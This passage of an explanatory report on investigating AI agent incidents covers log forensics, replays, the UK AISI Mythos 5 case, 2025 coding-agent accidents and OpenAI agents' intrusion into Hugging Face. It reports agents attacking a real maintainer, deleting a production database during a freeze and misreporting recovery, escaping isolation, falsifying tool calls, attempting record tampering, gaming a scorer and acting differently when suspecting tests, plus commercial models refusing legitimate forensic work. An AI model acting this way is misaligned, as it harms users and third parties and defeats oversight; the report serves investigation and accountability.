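| `agents/<id>/sessions/sessions.json` | An index of sessions, which can include the model, the message channel and the parent session |
| `openclaw.json` and its backups | Current and earlier settings, including permissions |
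| `workspace/` | The agent's instructions, skills and memory files |
| `cron/` | Scheduled tasks and the outcome of each run |
| `subagents/runs.json` | A temporary list of subagents |
| `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | The start and end of runs and tool calls |

Investigators should copy the runtime logs first. When OpenClaw starts or its logging settings change, it deletes log files older than 24 hours, so restarting a misbehaving agent could destroy evidence.

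The index maps each session's readable name to its transcript. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but keeps the transcript, renamed to end in `.deleted` and the time. An investigator should therefore check the transcript folder as well as the index.

In the transcript, each tool call has an `id`, a tool name and arguments. Its result has the same identifier, stored as `toolCallId`, along with the output, the time and an error flag. The runtime log has separate start and end entries for the call, each with that `toolCallId` and a `runId`, which identifies the run for one user interaction. The investigator can use `toolCallId` to pair each call with its result and check both against the log.

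Some mismatches between these files suggest tampering, but most also have innocent explanations:

| Finding | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| A call is in the log but not in the transcript | Someone edited the transcript, or the program crashed before saving the call |
| A call is in the transcript but not in the log | The log has expired, or someone deleted the entry |
| A transcript is in the folder but not in the index | Someone deleted the session, or OpenClaw cleaned up after a subagent |
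| A line's `parentId` matches no other line | Someone may have removed a line |
| A subagent is missing from `subagents/runs.json` | Probably routine cleanup, which by default happens within about an hour |

Gruber and Hilgert identify the first mismatch as a possible sign of tampering. A crash could also explain it, and an investigator would have to rule that out, for example by checking the operating system's log for an error at that time.

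To trace delegated work, the investigator looks for calls to `sessions_spawn`, which contain the task the main agent gave the subagent and the identifier of the subagent's session. The index may also name the parent in its `spawnedBy` field. In the subagent's transcript, the task has the role `user`, so it looks like a person's request. The investigator has to follow the identifier back to the parent to learn whether a person asked for the work. Scheduled tasks need a similar check, because they can run in the main session or in a separate one.

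Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions by origin: those the user requested directly, those the agent derived from an ambiguous request, those the agent started on its own, and those whose origin can't be determined from the records.

The model's input is the hardest part to reconstruct. OpenClaw doesn't store the assembled context window, which is the main part of the minimal record for a model call. The transcript preserves some of a memory file's content when the agent reads or edits the file, but it doesn't record changes a person made directly. The log can include a list of the tools available to the model, but the list has no session identifier, so an investigator has to infer from the time which run it belongs to.

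The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and did not examine network traffic or working memory. All the OpenClaw files come from the agent's own software, on a machine the agent may be able to alter, so the investigator still needs outside evidence, such as the email provider's records to confirm that an email was sent.

### Linking an action to earlier output

A timeline doesn't show which events depended on which, because an agent may use a value long after reading it, and two consecutive calls may be unrelated. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reconstructs these dependencies from an ordinary log. The system builds a graph whose nodes are tool calls and pieces of data, and links each piece of data to the calls that produced or used it.

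For a piece of data e produced by call j, the software collects a set K(e) of identifying strings, such as file names, web addresses and record numbers. It links e to a later call i if any of them appears in that call's arguments:

K(e) ∩ refs(argsᵢ) ≠ ∅, where j < i.

Like ContextRender, this would link the refund payment to the output of `find_customer` but not to the staff note. AgentTrails also collects weaker candidate links based on shared values or search terms, so the word "refund" might connect the note to the payment. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, which the software accepts only if they refer to existing nodes and fit the order of events. AgentTrails keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes distinct, so an investigator can grade them separately.

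Even an exact link doesn't prove where the model got a value. The amount of €84 appears in both Ana Silva's message and the order, so the model could have taken it from either.

The graph also helps trace errors forward. In one physics task, the agent calculates an intermediate value from several constants, then uses it in two later calculations before computing the final answer. If that value were wrong, the graph would show which results it affected. AgentTrails can also merge the graphs of several runs by matching similar calls. In a gene-analysis task, this showed that lower-scoring runs had made extra calls away from the main path. The same comparison could show where a failed refund run departed from successful ones.

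Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces and call their early results promising, but give no accuracy figures. An investigator therefore can't treat a missing link as evidence that two events were unrelated.

### Having a model find the decisive step

Reading hundreds of steps takes time, so researchers have tested whether models can find the one that led to a failure. Huo and colleagues describe Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that compares three approaches:

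- **All at once:** the model reads the whole record and names the step.
- **Step by step:** the model checks each step in turn.
- **Binary search:** the model repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining steps contains the error.

Binary search needs only about eight choices to find a step in a 200-step run, but one wrong choice discards the half containing that step. If each choice has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole search succeeds 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. On Who&When, even leading models did very poorly at finding the exact step.

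Newer methods reduce how much the model has to judge at once. AgentRx has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them and passes the violations to another model. In the refund run, a rule that refunds must go to the account that placed the order would catch step 12 but wouldn't identify the note from step 3 as the cause. For long coding runs, a method tested on the RootSE benchmark hides text that is probably irrelevant and lets the model retrieve details as needed. Huo and colleagues still describe the accuracy of the best models in 2026 as modest.

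In the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Zhu and Pu described earlier, AI models located failures less often when the records lacked the agent's inputs or contained little more than names and statuses.

In the two tests, Chen and colleagues asked for the step at which failure became inevitable, while Zhu and Pu asked for the step where it began. The refund mistake began at step 3, but the agent could have avoided it until step 12. Both steps matter to an investigator, who should treat the step a model names as a possible cause and test it in a replay.

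### Replay with recorded results and with one change

In the simplest replay, the investigator gives the model the recorded input for one step and checks whether it responds as before. In a longer replay, the harness returns the recorded tool results instead of running the tools, so the shop doesn't pay anyone again. This works only while the model makes the same calls. If it looks up a different customer, the harness has no recorded result to return. The investigator then has to either stop, run the tool on an isolated copy of the system, or have a simulator invent a result.

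To test a cause, the investigator changes one input and keeps the rest the same. For example, if the model paid C-2087 in 22 of 25 replays with the staff note and in 2 of 25 without it, the note very probably influenced the payment. But deleting the note just before step 12 may not remove its influence, because the model may already have written "the refund belongs on the older account" at step 6, and that sentence would still be in the input. Restarting from step 3 avoids this problem, but the new run is more likely to need tool results that nobody recorded.

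A single replay proves little because a model's output varies. Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw to behave identically across runs, even after holding constant everything they could control. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of recurring checks. They attribute such differences to random sampling, small changes in the assembled context and outside services that respond differently. If a failure happens in 20% of runs, the chance that it never appears is 33% in five replays and 0.4% in 25.

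A run can't be replayed faithfully if the provider has withdrawn the model, because a replay with its successor only shows how the successor behaves. Tools can change too. A new description of `issue_refund` could alter the model's choice even if the function works the same way, so the replay should use the recorded tool definitions as well as the recorded results.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

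The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, used replays to investigate an incident in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, whom the model had described as simulated. The investigators wanted to know whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the investigation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

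They restarted the run just before the model submitted the code, using a compaction summary in place of the earlier conversation. In every version, they replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. This imitated a run in which the model had learned these facts earlier.

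The researchers tested nine settings, ranging from zero to 16 clarifications, with 25 runs each and up to 50 turns per run. A simulator without internet access generated the tool results, drawing on the original transcripts where possible. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the maintainer and the attack.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack as often as before, including in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

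These results count against the idea that the model attacked only because it lacked information about the maintainer. Adding an explicit ban to the summary had a large effect, so the clarifications did not fail merely because the model ignored the text. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. Their evidence is that its invalid arguments always supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They acknowledge that they do not know enough about its training to establish why this happens.

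The replays started after the model had chosen its target and posted a misleading bug report, so they show why more information didn't stop an attack already under way. They explain much less about why the attack began in some runs and not others. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs.

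The gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite saying that it would. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap.

The replays also helped explain an odd refusal to continue in the original transcript's summarised reasoning. Similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of replays with summarised reasoning, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An investigator unaware of this possibility could mistake such a refusal for the agent's own decision.

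A model that recognises a replay may act differently than it would in real work, which can bias the results in either direction. If it thinks the tool results are invented, it may attack because it expects no harm. If it suspects a test of its alignment, it may hold back. In the replays, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated only 9% of the time. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it recognised simulations too often. It stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs in a separate set of 100 invented scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, but it also reasoned more about being tested for alignment, so its better record may not carry over to real work.

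The researchers could measure this awareness because they had the models' full reasoning text. An operator replaying a closed model usually gets only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the sentence that identifies the run as a test.

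## Coding-agent accidents of 2025 and what their records left unclear

UK AISI could replay Mythos 5's attack because it had the transcripts of its own tests. For the best-known coding-agent accidents of 2025, the public evidence consists only of screenshots, one user's transcript and company statements. In each case it leaves open a question that one or two more records could have settled.

### Replit and the data that supposedly could not be restored

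Jason Lemkin, who founded the software startup community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building a web app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs the code. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted the app's database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The main evidence is Lemkin's posts on X, starting on 18 July, which include screenshots of the agent's messages. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes many of them with their dates. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

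Without the full conversation, even basic facts are uncertain. Lemkin discovered the loss when he returned to the project, and his first post suggests it happened "between my last session and now", so the time of the deletion isn't public. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" after its database queries came back empty, but according to The Stack this explanation came from the agent. The agent also confessed in reply to a leading question from Lemkin, quoted by Tom's Hardware: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" Such explanations add little to what a reader could infer from a log. The database's log would show whether the queries came back empty just before the deletion.

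The accounts also differ about Lemkin's warnings. SaaStr says he told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change code during the freeze. The Register quotes his remark about the eleven warnings just after describing a different problem, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. A transcript would show what he had forbidden and when. The model's input at the time of the deletion would show whether the warnings were still in its context window. The warnings were only text, and SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent had direct access to live data because the app used a single database for development and production.

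After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback couldn't restore it. On 19 July he wrote that the agent was wrong and that the rollback had worked. The rollback feature was two months old. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), a post from Replit's database supplier Neon, describes checkpoints that save an app's code and data together. Replit also told users in its quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, that a rollback reverts database changes.

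The reason the agent made the false claim is less clear. SaaStr presents it as deception but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If so, the agent may have guessed. Or it may have tried to restore the data and misread an error. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need a record of the model's input when it answered, including its tool definitions, and of any attempts to restore the database. To refute the claim, Lemkin needed only a list of the saved versions from a source other than the agent. If he had believed the agent and waited, the claim could have become true, because Neon typically kept up to seven days of history and the versions from before 18 July would have expired around 25 July.

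Restoring the data could have damaged the evidence, because a rollback also reverted the agent's conversation, according to the quick-start guide. Replit's current documentation, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, says that users can roll forward again, but that new changes after a rollback put the later checkpoints on a separate branch of the history. Anyone who wants to investigate should therefore export the conversation and copy the damaged database before restoring anything.

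According to the current version of the same documentation, rollbacks leave the database unchanged by default, and production databases need a separate procedure. An agent would therefore be right if it told a user today that an ordinary rollback wouldn't restore the production database. To judge such a statement, an investigator needs the documentation as it was on the day the agent made it.

### Gemini CLI and a folder that may not have existed

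The second accident, dated 21 July 2025, has better public evidence. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to his GitHub report and to what it calls a purported record of the full conversation.

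Programmers picked the record apart on Hacker News, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. From the passages they quote, the sequence was roughly this:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the current folder and move its files to a folder called `anuraag_xyz project`.
2. The agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it tried to create the destination with the command `mkdir`.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which should move the files into that folder, one level up.
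4. It found the subfolders still in place and tried to move them one at a time.
5. It could not find the files afterwards. It told Gupta that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful.

According to Gupta, the destination never existed, so Windows treated its name as a new file name and each file overwrote the one before. He wrote this analysis with AI help and said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command. The incident database's summary presents the same explanation as an allegation.

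The programmers found problems with it. One wrote that `move` refuses to combine several files into one and stops with an error. Another wrote that the command creates a missing folder, which contradicts both Gupta and the first critic. A third noted that overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, but the output showed no such file. Several suspected the restrictions that keep the agent inside its project folder, because the destination was outside that folder.

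Two records made during the run could have separated these explanations:

| Explanation | Exit code of `mkdir` | One level up, just after the move |
|---|---|---|
| The folder was never created, and the files overwrote one another | Not 0 | A single file with the folder's name |
| The move worked, and the agent then looked in the wrong place | Probably 0 | A folder containing the files |
| The harness blocked or changed the commands | Could be either | Possibly neither |

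In the third case, an investigator would also need a record from the host machine, because the harness's log could be wrong about what it ran. The third critic raised this possibility, arguing that the commands on the screen should have left something in the destination if the agent had really run them. Gupta's transcript is good evidence of the conversation but much weaker evidence of what Windows did.

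Checking the folder before moving anything would probably have both prevented the loss and explained it. Instead, the agent went on to the next command and looked for the files only at the end.

### The altered Amazon Q extension

In July an attacker also tampered with the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub token with excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. Nudge Security describes the injected commands as a theoretical threat to files and cloud resources.

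On 23 July, AWS wrote in the bulletin that researchers had reported an attempted change and that the issue had not affected any end users. On 25 July, it updated the bulletin to acknowledge that customers had received the malicious code. The current page gives both dates but only the later text, so a reader who wants to compare the versions needs someone else's copy of the original.

It is unclear whether the code did anything on customers' machines. AWS says a syntax error kept it from executing. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* is more precise: the code ran whenever the extension started, but the error prevented it from calling the Amazon Q command-line program, which was supposed to carry out the attack. The error is fairly strong evidence that the attack failed, because a syntax error should stop the same code on every machine, whereas an agent may behave differently each time. But AWS reached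 its conclusion by inspecting the code, and its bulletin cites no records from the machines that had run it.

A host record from one of those machines could confirm the conclusion by showing whether the extension started the command-line program and how the program ended. AWS's servers might also have logged any resulting requests to the model. If such an attack had worked, the agent's log might have shown the attacker's instruction as an ordinary user request, and an investigator would have needed the extension's version number to suspect that the user hadn't written it.

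AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to stop using it, and Nudge Security reports that it also removed the version from the extension's official history. This protects customers but makes the evidence harder to find. But AWS published the version's SHA-256 hash, so anyone who kept a copy can show that it is the file AWS released. A company that finds altered software on its machines should save a copy in isolated storage before updating.

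### Antigravity and a wiped drive

Google launched Antigravity, a development tool built around an agent, in November 2025. A photographer and graphic designer known publicly as Tassos M used it to build an app for rating and sorting his photos, as How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025) reports. AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* dates the accident to 27 November. While clearing the project's cache, the agent reportedly ran this command:

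```
rmdir /s /q d:\
```

The command targeted the whole D: drive. `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt.

The evidence came from the user, who posted text from the chat and an 11-minute video, according to Windows Central. Most of the lost files were already on another drive, according to Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025). That backup therefore also preserves part of the drive's earlier state. Google said it was investigating, but the incident database's summary does not mention a finding.

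The public evidence doesn't establish why the command targeted the whole drive. PiunikaWeb (2025) quotes the agent's statement that its command "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive". The model may have written that path, or it may have written a longer one that changed on the way to the shell, as happened to hundreds of commands in the tests by Yang and colleagues. For example, a command that adds a folder name to `d:\` would target the whole drive if the name were blank. The first fault would require changing the model or its instructions, and the second would require changing the harness. An investigator would have to compare the model's original output with the arguments that `rmdir` received to determine which fault occurred.

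It is also unclear whether the agent had permission. It told the user, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that." But TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the agent was in Turbo mode, a setting that lets it run terminal commands without asking. Both could be true, since the user might have allowed commands in general without agreeing to delete the drive. A log of the setting and of the rule that allowed this command would be better evidence than the agent's statement.

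*CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes an Antigravity agent wiping a user's C: drive on 21 July 2026. This too is the user's own account. Windows normally keeps system files and users' settings on C:, so wiping it can also destroy the agent's logs. An agent that can delete files should send its records to another machine while it runs.

### Kiro and the dispute over an AWS disruption

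The last case has no public transcript or screenshots. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a disruption at AWS in December 2025. The report relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter and on other Amazon employees. Amazon published a reply, which Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?* dates to 20 February.

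| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or manual action |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | One system that customers use to explore their costs | AWS Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
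| Permission | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and nobody required a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Another incident | An earlier disruption involved Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The two accounts of the December disruption are mostly compatible. Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment, and the misconfigured role could have allowed it to. Amazon's published reply does not address Kiro's reported decision or the 13-hour figure. A narrower role might have prevented the harm whatever the agent chose, so Amazon has good reason to treat access controls as a cause. But neither the access controls nor "user error" explains why the agent chose to delete a working system.

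Amazon's position on the other incident is harder to interpret. It told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". The later denial is consistent with this if the second incident affected only internal systems, but nothing public shows whether Amazon meant that.

The record of Kiro's session would be the most useful evidence. It should show what the engineer asked for, whether Kiro requested authorisation, and who or what granted it. One senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", but that doesn't establish whether they had approved the plan beforehand. AWS's audit log might be less helpful, because it could list the deletion under the engineer's name if Kiro used the engineer's credentials. Amazon could also replay the task several times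 to find out how often Kiro chooses deletion.

TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon wrote an internal postmortem but never shared it publicly. Fortune (2026) describes an Amazon document, written for an operations meeting, that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Citing CNBC, Fortune reports that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. The document's version history, with the reason for the edit, might show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an inconvenient finding.

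### The public evidence compared

The table lists a record as public only if someone has published it or a copy of it. "Held privately" includes records that a company must have examined to reach its stated conclusion. Records marked "unknown" may still exist. Replit, Google and Amazon may have detailed logs that they have never mentioned, and may have good reasons, such as customers' privacy, not to publish them.

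| Record | Replit | Gemini CLI | Amazon Q | Antigravity | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation with the agent | Unknown; excerpts public | Public, from the user | Never made, if AWS is right that the attack failed | Held privately; excerpts public | Unknown |
| Damaging command as the agent wrote it | Unknown | Public, from the user | Never made, if AWS is right | Unknown; only the command that reportedly ran is public | Unknown |
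| Exit codes and host records | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| State before the damage | Held privately; the rollback restored it | Unknown | No damage reported | Held privately, in the user's partial backup | Unknown |
| Permissions in force | Held privately | Unknown | Held privately, for the attacker's token | Unknown; press reports mention Turbo mode | Held privately |
| Human approval of the damaging step | Never made, according to Lemkin | Unknown | Never made, if AWS is right | Never made, if Turbo mode was on | Second person's approval never made, according to employees; any other approval unknown |
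| Company's own investigation | Unknown | Unknown | Conclusions public; evidence held privately | Unknown | Held privately |

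## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 left much better evidence than the accidents of 2025, because two companies held separate records of it and OpenAI gave outside researchers over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of them apparently impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and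 took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the two companies' evidence matched

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that a language model that sorts security alerts helped to flag it. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to build a timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines because commercial models had refused the work, as their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

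A fuller technical timeline followed in late July. Willison (2026) calls it extremely detailed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a post named after the timeline. But Hugging Face's records covered only its own side of the intrusion. On 16 July, the company knew that autonomous agents had attacked it, but not which model they used.

OpenAI had records of the agents' work but hadn't connected them with the attack. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and to an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files they saved from that account included credentials for Hugging Face.

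On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them, meaning that it had replaced them so that the old ones no longer worked. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this reply was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face also reported two other matches:

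| Shared trace | OpenAI's evidence | Hugging Face's evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Files saved from the outside account | Credentials it had already rotated | Two attackers found the same leaked credentials |
| A hostname | The name of OpenAI's own package server | The same name, found in its investigation | Someone else had broken into that server |
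| An outside storage account | The place where the agents kept files | The same account, found in its investigation | Someone else used the account, whose login had leaked |

OpenAI writes only that the credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. This caution was reasonable, because OpenAI's agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. A match on a credential from inside Hugging Face's systems would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the two matching credentials came from there or from the public dataset.

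The three matches together are unlikely to be a coincidence. The agents' transcripts later supported the link. They show that the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut the attacker off. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

### From the company to the agent

These matches identified OpenAI's systems but not the individual agents. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages, so an entry under that credential could have come from any of them. In late June, agents used the credential to gain administrator access and then created their own accounts, which made the names in the service's records even less useful for identifying agents.

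OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads on 5 and 6 July, so the credential mainly obscures who did what in the weeks before the intrusion. Attribution remained difficult afterwards because the agents built their new message board inside the same package service, where any of them could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted as another. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys, which they used to sign 429 messages. A valid signature links a message to the holder of a key, but an investigator still has to find out which run held the key.

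Wijk and colleagues therefore traced messages back to the tool calls that had written them. At first they didn't know whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. Once they had most of the transcripts, they found that it usually did. Most of this work would have been unnecessary if each run had used a separate credential and the package service had recorded it with every message.

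### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message-board entries available |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | About 150,000 at first, then the full 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
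| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

There were far more entries than messages because entries were short, so agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The researchers wrote software that looked for numbered pieces, put them in order and tried to decode the result. They identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and think the unclassified entries contain a few thousand more, which would bring the total to over 70,000.

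The 1.2 million entries all began with "zz", a prefix the agents had adopted for their messages. The same storage area held another 18.8 million entries without the prefix. Wijk and colleagues checked these with help from an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they were not deliberate messages.

The transcripts were harder to select. OpenAI had found the first 285 by searching for signs of known intrusion steps, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search favours agents whose actions resemble what investigators already know. On their second visit, the researchers took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers found the agents behind only three in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. In a larger sample of about 300 messages about the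 attack, it could trace only 25%.

After this result, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location followed by "zz". The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set, and brought the total to about 1,300.

The additional transcripts also let the researchers correct mistakes. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. The researchers had offered to finish with the smaller set of transcripts as long as they could describe its limits, and OpenAI had at first accepted because a fuller set would take much longer to assemble. If OpenAI had not changed course, the published account would have relied on transcripts covering only about 30% of the agents' activity.

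### Missing activity and estimated times

On the third visit, the researchers repeated the test with 100 new messages. They found the tool call that had written 93 of them and the likely author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts preserve only a bit over 90% of it. Because the sample was small, the true share of messages that can be traced to a tool call could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

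The test also covers only the main board. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages through the package service went there, but some agents exchanged files through outside services. An agent that took part in the attack without posting on the board would not have appeared in the sample.

Much of the missing activity was lost when an agent's container, the isolated environment in which it worked, reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. The researchers could identify such gaps because the agent's messages stayed on the board, which kept a record outside the container. One agent noticed messages under its name that it didn't remember sending. The researchers estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also ended too early.

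The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that recovering them all would take too much time and computing power. The researchers instead looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running the command `date`. If two such moments t₁ and t₂ are n transcript messages apart, they estimated the time of the k-th message after the first as

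t = t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁).

Suppose an agent checked the time at 14:00 and again at 14:10, 50 messages later. The estimated time of the 20th message would then be 14:04. This assumes that every message took equally long, so a single slow command can make the estimate wrong.

To test the method, the researchers hid known times one at a time and estimated each from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. The test makes the method look better than it is, because known times tend to occur close together, where estimating is easy.

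OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The transcript already contained times for ten of these, which were accurate to within a few seconds. The estimates for the other ten were accurate to within a few minutes, which is enough for an hourly chart of activity but often not for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first.

Agents had also falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, though every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified calls.

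Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the service. The researchers found failed attempts to change or delete messages, but no successful ones. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had sent the messages to separate storage as the agents wrote them, the researchers would have had a clean copy to compare with the board.

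### Relying on a model that took part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers could read only a small part themselves. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. METR and Redwood also depended on OpenAI, the company they were investigating, to turn off safeguards that at first interfered with the analysis. Hugging Face had solved the same problem by switching to a model it ran itself.

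The researchers ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or considering whether to alert them. The model listed the most relevant passages in each portion of a transcript and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, looked up their context and wrote a report. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers checked what they could.

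Wijk and colleagues describe several mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and the model's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the report made it sound too serious.

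The researchers found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Repeating some of the searches on the same transcripts with a second model from another developer would have made shared blind spots less likely.

The results also depended on how the researchers defined what they were looking for. A strict definition suggested that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser definitions gave about 50%. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls.

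Even the motive for the attack is somewhat uncertain. According to OpenAI, the agents wanted to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. The researchers had the model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

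| | Learning about the scorer | Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that mentioned this motive | 97 | 89 |
| Agents for which it was the main motive | About 60 | About 30 |

These figures favour the researchers' view, but the researchers didn't check the labels in detail, and they acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might look for another agent's transcript because it contained a solution or because it showed how the scorer had judged a solution.

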